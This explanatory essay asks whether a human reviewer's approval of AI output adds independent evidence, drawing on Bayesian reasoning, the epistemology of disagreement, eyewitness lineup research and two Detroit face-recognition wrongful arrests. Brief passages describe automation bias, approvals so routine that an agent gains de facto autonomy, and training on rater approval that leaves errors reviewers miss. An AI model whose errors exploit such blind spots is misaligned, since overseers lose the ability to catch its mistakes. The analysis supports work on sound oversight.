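# Does a human reviewer add independent evidence about an AI's output?

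## What it takes for a second judgment to count as evidence

In human review, a person judges an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. For example, a radiologist confirms a program's reading of an X-ray, or an engineer accepts code that a language model wrote. This person is called the reviewer, or "validator" in some technical documents. Regulators often want such a reviewer. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and intervene or halt them (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*).

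A second judgment can make an AI's output safer to rely on, but a reviewer's approval gives no reason to trust the output more if the reviewer would have approved it whether or not it was right. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that where approvals are a formality, an AI agent in effect has more autonomy than the company's policy grants it.

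### How much an approval is worth

If a model is right 90% of the time, the odds that a given output is right are 9 to 1 before any review. When a reviewer approves the output, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) multiplies those odds by the approval's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that the reviewer approves a correct output divided by the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong one. The chance of approving a wrong output is the reviewer's miss rate.

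Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the reviewer approves 95% of the correct ones and misses 20% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then approves 855 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so 2.3% of the 875 approved outputs are wrong. The table shows the same calculation for reviewers who miss more.

| Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Share of all outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong | Share of rejected outputs that are wrong |
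|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 93.5% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 1 | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The reviewer in the bottom row approves right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so their approval is no evidence that an output is right. This is easy to overlook from outside. Nine in ten of the outputs this reviewer approves are right, but only because the model is right that often. The reviewer also rejects one output in twenty, so the logs show occasional objections. All three reviewers treat correct outputs identically, so we can distinguish them only by how they treat wrong ones, and a good model produces few of those.

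Only the wrong outputs that this particular model produces matter here. An editor who catches every misspelling has a low miss rate with a careless typist but may have a high one with a language model, which hardly ever misspells a word and sometimes invents a source. Ghanem concludes that independence is always a property of a pair, never of one party alone, because the same checker may be independent of one producer and correlated with another.

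### Why two good judges agree

Two good judges agree mostly because both are right, so high agreement between a reviewer and a model does not show that one is echoing the other. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines two students who each answer five sixths of their logic questions correctly. If every question has two possible answers, the students can disagree only when one of them errs, which happens on at most a third of the questions. They must therefore agree on at least two thirds, even if neither has seen the other's paper. If their errors are independent, they agree on 72%.

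A reviewer's judgment is independent evidence if nothing links it to the model's answer except the truth. This is called conditional independence, and it means that once we know the truth, the model's answer doesn't help us predict the reviewer's judgment. The forum essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives an everyday example. Suppose a sprinkler runs mostly at night. Nightfall then makes a slippery pavement more likely, but someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the hour. In a review, the truth corresponds to the sprinkler, the model's answer to the hour, and the reviewer's judgment to the pavement.

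Barnett's definition requires two things. Among cases where the claim is true, learning that one judge accepts it must not change the chance that the other does. The same must hold among cases where the claim is false. For a reviewer, the definition applies to the unaided judgment, which is the answer he or she would give to the same case without having seen the model's.

When two judgments are conditionally independent, their agreement is much stronger evidence than either judgment alone. If the two students' answers are conditionally independent, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, an answer they share is right 25 times out of 26 (96%), compared with 83% for either student alone. If one student copied the other, they agree on every question, and the shared answer is still right only 83% of the time.

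### Goldman's followers and Lackey's reply

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyzed the general case of copying. He asked how a layperson should choose between rival experts, and in particular whether to side with the larger camp. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, they are exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing the guru's view again from a follower should not make anyone more confident in it.

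The proof is short. Let X be the source, Y the other person and H the claim. The likelihood ratio for the two of them believing H is a product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much evidence X's belief provides on its own. A blind follower believes H whenever X does, so the right-hand bracket is 1 divided by 1 and adds nothing. Goldman observes that this can also be true of a follower who isn't blind. Y might go along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but the bracket still equals 1 as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector of X. If X is the model and Y is the reviewer, the right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio of an approval. The reviewer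 with the 95% miss rate is a non-discriminating reflector who goes along with the model 95% of the time.

Goldman describes two ways for Y to do better. Y may form the belief independently of X, as another eyewitness would. Or Y's belief may depend on X without being an uncritical copy, as when Y listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and agrees only after finding that those objections fail. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth and holds that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does hold for a follower who fits Goldman's description, but it doesn't show how many real followers fit it.

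Jennifer Lackey's chapter argues against the assumption that several equally qualified opponents count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent of one another, according to Christensen and Lackey's (2013) *Introduction* to a volume on disagreement. Barnett retells the argument with an exam. Anna gives one answer to a question, Beth and Chad give the other, and Chad copied from Beth. Does Chad's answer add anything to Beth's?

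Lackey thinks Chad adds evidence when he copies Beth's solution, unless he copies it blindly. If he checked the solution before adopting it, it is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he didn't check it but satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is a small piece of evidence about Beth. Lackey calls both cases autonomous dependence, in which the copier assesses the source, watches for signs of error and compares the answer with his other beliefs.

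Barnett accepts these verdicts and explains them without giving up on independence. The test is whether an observer could have been certain in advance that Chad would agree with Beth. If Chad finds half of Beth's mistakes, the observer could not have been certain, so Chad's agreement counts as evidence. A reviewer who did as well with the 90% model, passing every correct output and half of the wrong ones, would cut the error rate among approved outputs from 10% to 5.3%. If instead Chad always double-checks but is known never to change an answer, the observer could have been certain he would agree, so his agreement adds no evidence, however long he spent checking.

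The copier who vets his source is the more instructive case for AI. Barnett points out that the evidence in that case comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth, which an observer could have learned about even if Chad had missed the exam. Similarly, a hospital learns something when an experienced physician studies a diagnostic model and decides to trust it, but it learns this only once. If the physician then approves a thousand outputs based only on that trust, the approvals provide no information about which outputs are wrong.

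Goldman and Lackey both allow that a reviewer who sees the model's answer first can still add evidence. For Goldman, the approval counts to the extent that the reviewer would have rejected a wrong answer. For Lackey, it counts if the reviewer exercised judgment in relying on the model. They seem to disagree about a conscientious reviewer who reads everything, weighs it and never catches an error. That reviewer meets Lackey's description of autonomous dependence, but their approval is as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Goldman's test is better for deciding how far to trust an approved output, because careful reviewing only helps if it stops some wrong outputs.

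A reviewer who knows that the model is more accurate may do well to defer to it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, discusses an argument of this kind from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone who always follows a better judge makes mistakes at that judge's rate, whereas someone who occasionally overrules the judge makes mistakes at their own, higher rate in those cases. Lackey answers that it would be better still to follow the judge except when the verdict is highly doubtful, which is true for anyone who can recognise such verdicts. Deferring completely may be a sensible way for a reviewer to improve their own accuracy, but their approval then adds no evidence for anyone who has already seen the model's answer.

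Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague, Nancy, told her so. Matilda has not seen the test results. Lackey argues that an expert ought to be able to answer questions about what she asserts, which Matilda cannot do. A patient who thought he had two diagnoses would also be counting Nancy's twice.

### Four routes to dependence

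Copying is the most visible link between a reviewer and a model, but a reviewer who has never seen the model's answer can still be linked to the model in other ways.

*Exposure* is dependence that arises because the reviewer saw the model's answer before judging. Similarly, a guest who is told that the soup needs salt before tasting it will probably find it bland. When the earlier opinion comes from a machine, exposure often leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without giving contrary evidence enough weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting errors: people overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) with the idea that the machine's recommendation replaces vigilant reasoning. Expertise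 is a weak protection. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts and novices were both susceptible, and training alone did not prevent the errors.

Exposure to an AI's output can sway a reviewer for good reasons as well as bad ones. For example, a reviewer may reasonably defer to a model with a better record, but the approval still loses its value as independent evidence.

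*Shared evidence* is dependence that arises because reviewer and model judge from the same image, text or record. Two people who read the same smudged receipt may both take a 1 for a 7, even if they never discuss it. In Dietrich and List's model of jury voting, the truth affects jurors only through a shared body of evidence. The jurors are independent of one another given that evidence, but not given the truth. Adding jurors then makes it clearer what the evidence suggests, but if the evidence is misleading, as with the receipt, a hundred careful readers will report a 7. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independent opinion. Which one applies depends on factors such as the evidence that people perceive in common. A reviewer who shares the model's evidence can help most by getting evidence the model didn't have, such as an X-ray from another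 angle or information from a phone call to the shop.

*Shared blind spots* are a different problem, in which the evidence is good enough but the judges make the same mistakes. This happens because the same cases are hard for both, or because both learned from similar sources. Two colleagues who learned to spell "supersede" with a c will miss the error in each other's drafts, though a better speller would catch it. Barnett gives a purer example, in which millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody ever misapplies it. Even if they all discovered it separately, when a million of them declare a chicken male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, the same as if only one had.

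Goldman thought such links were so common that nobody should assume they are absent, since people in the same field have usually learned, directly or indirectly, from some of the same third parties. How far this applies to a person and a language model is an open question. Ghanem expects less overlap between a person and a model than between two models, because the person and the model learned by different processes and from different data, but adds that only measurement can show whether this is true of a given pair. A person also has some knowledge that the machines lack entirely. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking AI-produced research, concedes that a claim will appear to have no problems if every software tool misreads it in the same way, and that only a human who knows what the claim was supposed to mean will notice the error.

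*Selection* is dependence that arises because somebody picked the output, or trained the model, to look right to people like the reviewer. If a landlord paints over damp before a viewing, even a sharp-eyed visitor with no prior opinion can't see it, so the visitor's approval is weaker evidence that the flat is dry. Training a language model on people's ratings can have a similar effect, because it penalises the errors that raters notice but not the ones they miss. The reviewer then misses a larger share of the model's errors, despite being as careful and skilled as before.

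Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has committed to one prevents that answer from influencing the reviewer. Both can still be misled by the same thing, such as a smudged receipt, a common misspelling or fresh paint.

### Independent and useless, dependent and valuable

A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is conditionally independent of any model, but approves half of the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the reviewer's approval provides no evidence that an output is correct.

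A reviewer can also be fairly accurate without adding any evidence. Barnett imagines a "noisy" copier who rolls a die before each question, writes down Beth's answer on a one to five, and the opposite on a six. If Beth is right 90% of the time, this copier is right about 77% of the time. But the copier's answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's, because it depends only on her answer and the die roll.

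A reviewer who is influenced by the model's answer can still provide stronger evidence than one who works independently. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time might have two possible reviewers, a novice and an expert. The novice works without seeing the model's answers and is right 60% of the time, approving 60% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. The novice's approval lowers the chance of error from 10% to 6.9%. The expert sees the model's answer first and is influenced by it, approving 95% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. The expert's approval lowers the chance of error to 3.4%. Working alone, the same expert would have approved just as many correct outputs but only 10% of the wrong ones, lowering the chance of error to 1.2%. Seeing the answer first makes the expert's approval weaker evidence, but the expert is still the better choice of the two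 reviewers.

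## The police lineup: testing whether a witness is using memory

In a police lineup, a witness looks at one suspect and several people the police know to be innocent, whom psychologists call fillers. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or say that the culprit isn't there. American witnesses typically see six photographs, according to Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, while British police show short videos of nine people, one after another.

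The police have a suspect before they hear from the witness, much as a model has an answer before the reviewer looks. They want to know whether the witness remembers the same person. If the witness works out whom they suspect and picks that person for that reason, the police may mistake their own opinion for confirmation. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reports that by May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations listed 3,676 exonerations since 1989, 995 of which involved a mistaken identification.

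A lineup can be understood as an experiment in which someone who never saw the crime should find the suspect only by luck. Psychologists test this by showing the lineup to people who were not at the scene, called mock witnesses, and asking them to pick out the suspect. They often also give them the real witness's description of the culprit. If a six-person lineup is fair, about one in six mock witnesses will succeed, as Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*.

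### The cue that each safeguard removes

*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, by the psychologists Wixted and Mickes (2025), describes what researchers call a "pristine" lineup. It has one suspect and at least five fillers, and each of its rules removes a way for the witness to choose without using memory.

The fillers are meant to keep the suspect's appearance from singling him out. If the witness described a man with a scar and only the suspect has one, anybody who has heard the description can pick him out. The police therefore choose fillers who fit the description as well as he does. It is probably better if the fillers don't resemble him in other ways. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, review evidence that such fillers work better than close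 lookalikes, because they raise correct picks of guilty suspects by more than they raise wrong picks of innocent ones. One proposed explanation is that a witness can use only the features on which the faces differ.

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect may give it away, even without noticing, perhaps by asking the witness to take another look at number four. A "blind" administrator can't do this because they don't know which person is the suspect. *Eyewitness Error*, by the Center on Wrongful Convictions, endorses blind administration for this reason.

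Being invited to a lineup suggests to witnesses that the police have caught somebody, so they may pick whichever face looks most like the person they remember. Warning them that the culprit may be absent reduces guessing because it removes that reason to choose. Menne and colleagues recommend a fuller version of the warning, which also tells witnesses that rejecting a lineup without the culprit is as important as picking the culprit from a lineup that includes him.

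Witnesses also learn things after they choose. An officer who says "good, that's who we thought" can make a hesitant witness certain, and EBP Society's *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites research which found that such feedback inflates confidence even in witnesses who are wrong. By the trial, the witness also knows that prosecutors thought the case was strong enough to bring. So immediately after the choice, before anyone has reacted to it, the administrator asks how sure the witness is.

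These rules can't fix a lineup in which the police suspected the man because of his face. Wixted and Mickes warn that an identification is unlikely to be reliable if he was put in the lineup because he resembles a publicized photograph of the culprit, a problem that also arises with face-recognition matches.

### What a pick is worth

Suppose that a fair six-person lineup doesn't contain the culprit and that 30% of witnesses pick somebody anyway. Since nobody in the lineup matches their memory better than anyone else, the picks spread evenly, and a sixth of them, or 5% of all witnesses, land on the innocent suspect. The other 25% pick a filler, which does little harm because the police know at once that the witness was wrong. Someone checking a reviewer can get the same information by mixing known errors in with a model's real outputs and seeing whether the reviewer approves them.

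Suppose also that 50% of witnesses pick the culprit when he is there. The likelihood ratio of a pick is then 50 divided by 5, or 10. If half of police suspects are guilty, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 91%. The assumed 50% may be a little low. In *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,584 participants, who correctly identified the culprit an average of 59% of the time when he was present.

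If the suspect has a scar and the fillers don't, the 30% of witnesses who would have picked somebody all pick the suspect, so an innocent suspect is six times as likely to be picked as before. Guilty suspects are also picked more often, because witnesses who would have guessed at a filler now guess at the culprit. If 28% of witnesses would have picked a filler from the fair lineup with the culprit in it, correct picks rise from 50% to 78%. But the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.6, and a pick now raises the chance of guilt only to 72%. A police department that judged its lineups by how many culprits witnesses picked would think they had improved.

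Sometimes the police show the witness only the suspect, with no fillers, a procedure called a showup. Wixted and Mickes estimate that confident identifications are about 80% accurate when a showup is highly suggestive, compared with about 95% for pristine lineups.

### Separating memory from bias and guessing

A count of witnesses' picks doesn't show why they made them. Menne and colleagues estimate the reasons with a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each choice as the end of a path through several hidden steps. When the culprit is in a six-person lineup, the steps are as follows.

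1. With probability dP, the witness detects the culprit and picks him.
2. A witness who doesn't detect him picks him anyway with probability b, because he stands out from the fillers.
3. A witness who does neither guesses with probability g, and each of the six faces is equally likely.
4. Everyone else rejects the lineup.

When the culprit is absent, the witness detects his absence with probability dA and rejects the lineup. The remaining steps, including b and g, are the same as before, except that the suspect who stands out is now innocent.

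A witness whose memory gives no answer therefore picks the suspect with probability x = b + (1 − b)g/6, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The likelihood ratio of a pick is

[dP + (1 − dP)x] ÷ [(1 − dA)x]

The fair lineup above corresponds to dP = 44%, dA = 50%, g = 60% and b = 0. x is then 10%, so 50% of witnesses pick a guilty suspect and 5% pick an innocent one. If the suspect stands out enough to raise b to 50%, those figures become 75% and 27.5%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 2.7, although the witnesses remember as much as before. If they remember nothing, dP and dA are both zero and the ratio is 1 for any b and g. Goldman calls such witnesses non-discriminating reflectors of the police.

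Researchers run experiments in which they know whether the culprit is in the lineup, and estimate the four probabilities from how often witnesses pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup. Filler picks let the researchers tell bias from guessing, since guesses land mostly on fillers and biased picks never do. In one check of the model, the suspect was the only person without a large birthmark, and the estimate of b rose, as it should.

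Menne and colleagues used the model to study a practical problem in Germany, where the law requires police to alter filler photographs until nobody could recognize the people in them. Police can do this by blending faces together, but blending can leave blurs and double edges, so the suspect's photograph may be the only one that looks unaltered. In a test with 753 mock witnesses, simultaneous lineups with blended fillers were less fair than those with ordinary photographs. Eyewitnesses showed the same bias when the researchers discouraged them from rejecting the lineup and told them that one photograph might stand out. With ordinary instructions, the effect disappeared. People who were trying to match faces to a memory apparently ignored the blurring. The presence of a cue that would let witnesses cheat therefore doesn't prove that they used it, and the surest way to find out is to look at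 their choices.

### How far to trust a confident witness

In a recent survey of memory experts that Science Focus describes, 90% agreed that a witness's confidence can indicate accuracy if the police follow best practice and ask about it immediately, though psychologists used to think it was a poor guide. Some of the best evidence that confidence can be informative comes from an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, in which 6,230 people saw a mock crime from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet. The table uses counts from Wixted and Mickes's reanalysis of the data for lineups that showed all six faces at once. No one in the culprit-absent lineups was designated the innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted a sixth of the picks from those lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

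| Witness's response | Culprit present | Culprit absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect, high confidence | 29.8% | 0.65% | 46 |
| Picks the suspect, medium confidence | 15.8% | 1.4% | 11 |
| Picks the suspect, low confidence | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4 |
| Picks a filler | 15.2% | 33.7% | 0.45 |
| Rejects the lineup | 20.4% | 59.5% | 0.34 |

Taken together, the picks of a suspect have a likelihood ratio of about 9.5, close to the 10 of the invented example, but the ratio for a confident pick is more than ten times the ratio for a hesitant one. The last two rows are evidence of innocence. A rejection, for instance, cuts the odds of guilt to about a third. Solving the processing tree's equations for these counts shows that witnesses detected the culprit 61% of the time when he was present but detected his absence only 14% of the time.

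Real cases are harder to study because researchers don't know which suspects were guilty. The main evidence comes from a field study with the Houston Police Department, which ran blind lineups for 348 witnesses to robberies. The suspect was picked by 114 witnesses and a filler by 104, while 130 picked nobody. In 2016 Wixted and colleagues fitted a model of memory strength to the results. They estimated that only 35% of the suspects were guilty, and that confident picks of a suspect would be about 97% correct if half of the suspects were guilty. The share of guilty suspects matters a good deal for weaker evidence. A pick with a likelihood ratio of 10 leaves a 9% chance that the suspect is innocent if half of all suspects are guilty, but a 16% chance if only 35% are.

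Filler picks allow a rough check of the Houston result without a model. In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, witnesses should pick the innocent suspect about once for every five times they pick a filler. Confident witnesses picked 71 suspects and 17 fillers, which implies that at most three or four of those suspects were innocent and at least 95% of the suspect picks were correct. Witnesses with low confidence picked 15 suspects and 54 fillers, so as many as 11 of those 15 suspects may have been innocent.

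This reasoning assumes that the lineups were fair, but Steblay and Wells (2020) and Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) worried that innocent suspects often matched the witness's description better than the fillers did. If innocent suspects drew as many confident picks as all the fillers combined, up to 17 of the 71 could have been innocent, and accuracy might be as low as 76%.

Wixted and Mickes have two answers. First, 48 mock witnesses who were given the descriptions picked out the suspects no more often than chance would predict. That is good evidence against a giveaway in the description, but it can't show whether the real witnesses had, for example, already seen the suspect's photograph online. To address that possibility, Wixted and Mickes refitted their model so that innocent suspects could seem more familiar than fillers, and the estimates did not change. The same method had detected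 this bias when they added it to simulated data. This second answer is a good one, though it relies on the model's assumptions about memory and on a few hundred witnesses.

Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi found that 87% of confident picks in Houston were of the suspect when the witness had a good view, but only 71% when the view was poor. Wixted and Mickes point out that these percentages differ from the share of identified suspects who were guilty, because most wrong picks are of fillers. In the laboratory data, 98% and 96% of confident suspect identifications were correct in conditions with almost the same two percentages.

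Confidence seems to be a worse guide to accuracy when the witness had a very bad view. In an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, only 19 of 1,194 people who saw the culprit from a simulated 20 meters confidently identified a suspect, and 63% of those identifications were correct. Wixted and Mickes reply that most witnesses in such conditions know they didn't see enough, and that a few careless participants could distort the result for so small a group. Both points are fair, but the rarity of such confident witnesses doesn't help a court that has to judge one.

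The realism of experiments is also in dispute. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* tested children and adults with more immersive recordings and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments first showed how easily misleading questions can alter a memory, told Science Focus that Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018) accepts that many people have underrated witnesses but sees a comparable risk of overrating them. The two camps have since moved closer. Wixted and Ryan Fitzgerald, one of the Houston critics, both signed a joint statement, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues' *Eyewitness suspect identification* (2025). The signatories agree that the value of a witness's confidence depends on how the police chose the suspect, how they ran the test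 and when they asked.

### Why the first test counts most

A lineup changes the memory it tests. Wixted explains in UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice* that an innocent suspect enters the witness's memory during the first lineup and, if the police show him again, may look familiar for that reason alone. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* gives the example of David Lee Wiggins, whom a Texas court convicted of raping a 14-year-old girl. The victim had identified him in a photo lineup and again in person, but he was the only man to appear both times. DNA evidence later cleared him. Her second identification seemed to confirm the first, but she may simply have recognized him from the photo lineup.

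Records of wrongful convictions suggest that many witnesses who were certain in court had been less sure at the start. Brandon Garrett examined 161 DNA exonerations that involved a mistaken witness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* reports that in almost 57% of them, witnesses recalled that at first they had been unsure, had picked someone else or nobody, or had not seen the culprit's face. Wixted's larger analysis, published in 2025, covered more than 900 exonerations. His team found accounts of the first identification in 208 of them, according to Science Focus. Only 18 of those witnesses had confidently identified the defendant. The other 190 had rejected the lineup, picked a filler or identified him hesitantly.

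The 18 cases show that a confident first identification can be wrong. It is harder to say how often that happens, because every defendant in the analysis was innocent, and we would also need to know how often witnesses confidently identify guilty people on the first test. The accounts also cover less than a quarter of the cases, and they may not be typical, since a lawyer trying to free a client has more reason to track down a hesitant first identification than a confident one. Still, in most of the cases with a record, the witness's first response was at best weak evidence against the defendant, but American courts tend to hear the later identification instead. *The science of human memory versus the federal rules of evidence* (2026) argues that the rules give priority to what a witness says at trial, under oath and open to cross-examination.

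A witness's memory can also change before the police test it. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) studied witnesses who look for the culprit on social media. Their 285 participants watched a 30-second film of a man stealing a handbag in a bar. Some then searched a mock social network that included the thief's profile, others searched a version with a lookalike's profile instead, and a control group did something unrelated. A week later, everyone viewed a six-person lineup containing either the thief or the lookalike, with a warning that the man from the film might not be there.

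When the thief was in the lineup, 45% of the control group and 45% of those who had seen his profile picked him, compared with 11% of those who had seen the lookalike. The researchers had expected that seeing the lookalike might also lead witnesses to pick him, but when he replaced the thief in the lineup, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they made a mistake. Each combination of search and lineup had only about 40 to 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

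The lookalike also made rejections uninformative. In the control group, 34% of participants rejected the lineup when the thief was in it and 61% when he wasn't, so a rejection was some evidence that the police had the wrong man. Among those who had seen the lookalike online, the figures were 56% and 55%.

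## A face-recognition match confirmed by a witness

Police use face-recognition software when a camera has recorded somebody they can't name. The software compares the picture with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches, and an analyst decides whether any of them shows the same person. If the analyst chooses someone, a detective may put that person in a lineup. When a witness then picks the same person, the police seem to have two identifications, one from the software and one from the witness.

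In three known cases in Detroit, the face-recognition match and the witness's identification were both wrong. Court records from two of the cases, Robert Williams's and Porcha Woodruff's, show what evidence each person who approved the match had.

### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police arrested Williams for the theft in January 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side's account of the investigation.

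The store's camera filmed the thief from above and at a distance, and his hat shaded his face. A detective asked for a search using a blurry still from the video. The Michigan State Police ran it and sent back one name, Williams, whose expired driver's license photograph had come up as a match. The state also had a newer photograph of him, which had not come up. The report included a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead. It gave no similarity score and no other candidates, and the Detroit police asked for neither. An analyst can add information by noticing a difference between two faces that the software missed, but the image from the video showed very little of the thief's face, and nobody in Detroit checked the result.

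The detective who took over the case put Williams's current license photograph in a lineup with five others. A salesperson who had talked with the thief face to face, in good light, for about 25 seconds could have checked the match against their memory of him. But the company didn't want to force its employees to appear in court, and nobody who had been in the store viewed the lineup.

The detective showed it instead to a loss-prevention contractor for the store. She had not been there during the theft and had never seen the thief or Williams in person. She had only seen the surveillance video. At the lineup, she compared the six photographs with a still she had brought from the video and picked Williams. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had found a match, and the detective in charge, who knew which photograph showed Williams, stood a few feet away.

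The lineup could not test the contractor's memory of the thief, because she had none. She repeated the software's comparison using the same video, so her pick could help only if she noticed something in the picture that the software had got wrong. She also knew there was a match to find.

The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that the contractor had identified Williams, but did not mention that she had never seen the thief. A supervisor from the timekeeping office signed the request, and a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. The detective did not send the video to the prosecutor or the magistrate. They could have rejected a request that looked weak on paper, but this one left out the case's main weakness.

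The police had better evidence available. They thought the same thief had stolen from other stores, and they had a license plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. They also never asked where he was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When officers showed him the still, he held it up to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the police later called their own work on the case "shoddy."

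### Porcha Woodruff

The witness in Woodruff's case was a driver who had met the culprit. In January 2023, a gunman took his car. The driver had spent part of that day with a woman he didn't know, and the police came to suspect that she had helped the gunman. The next day, a woman handed in the driver's stolen phone at a gas station, where a camera filmed her. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what followed.

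The officer on the case, LaShauntia Oliver, sent images from the gas station to the department's intelligence unit, and a face-recognition search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, but the court found no evidence of how he did so. An analyst then reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. All three judged from the same low-quality picture, in which the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline, and the analyst and manager were checking a name the investigator had already chosen.

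The driver could add much more than they could, because he had spent hours with the woman and his memory didn't come from the video. That memory may have been poor, since he had been drinking with her and thought she might have drugged him. He looked at six photographs, including a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff, and picked Woodruff's. Oliver asked if he was sure, and he said yes.

A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant. By then the police had another lead. A man they had arrested in the stolen car had recognized a picture of the woman in the video as a Facebook friend called Trinidad. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video, though the judge later noted that a tattoo can fade or be out of view.

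Police arrested Woodruff on February 16. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman filmed at the gas station 17 days earlier did not look pregnant. Oliver knew as soon as she saw Woodruff that they had the wrong person, but believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff left jail that evening, and the charges stood until March 7. In both cases the mistake became obvious once an officer compared the pictures with the actual person, which nobody had done before the arrest.

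### Why a witness is likely to pick a lookalike

The driver's mistake is harder to explain than the contractor's, because the driver had evidence of his own. He made it because of how Woodruff came to be in the lineup.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 looks enough like a culprit to fool a witness. If the police suspect an innocent man because of a phone record, he is very unlikely to be one of these lookalikes. But a database of five million people contains about 50 of them, and a face search puts them at the top of its list. Michigan's database held more than five million arrest photographs several years ago, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Woodruff's lawsuit. If the culprit has never been arrested in the state, every candidate is innocent, and the best match is the innocent person whose face the software rates as most similar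 to the culprit's.

This is dependence through selection, which also arises when developers train a language model on human approval. The software picks a suspect who looks like the culprit, and the witness then judges the suspect on the same resemblance. The witness is more likely to misidentify an innocent suspect the software chose than another innocent suspect, so the two identifications are not conditionally independent, even if nobody tells the witness about the match.

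Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup and pick an ordinary innocent suspect 4% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pick is 60 divided by 4, or 15. If they pick an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, the ratio is only 2. The table shows how likely the suspect is to be guilty after a pick, for different chances of guilt beforehand.

| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, if innocent suspects are ordinary (ratio 15) | After a pick, if innocent suspects are lookalikes (ratio 2) |
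|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 67% |
| 20% | 79% | 33% |
| 4% | 38% | 8% |

The bottom row uses a remark by James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, that the software on its own would misidentify people 96% of the time. His figure was an impression rather than a measurement, and the true rate depends on the software, the picture and the database. But if a search returns 73 candidates, at least 72 are wrong, so the result depends heavily on how well the analyst chooses.

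The usual safeguards don't solve this problem. A blind administrator can't give hints, but a witness can pick out a lookalike without one. Mock witnesses who have only a verbal description might judge the lineup fair, because the resemblance may lie in details the description leaves out. Asking how confident the witness is may also help less than usual, since a witness could easily be confident but wrong about a face that closely fits their memory.

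The three Detroit cases don't show how often witnesses pick lookalikes that a search has found. The witness picked the wrong person in all three, but if a witness had rejected the lineup, there would probably have been no arrest and no lawsuit.

### What else can influence the person who checks a match

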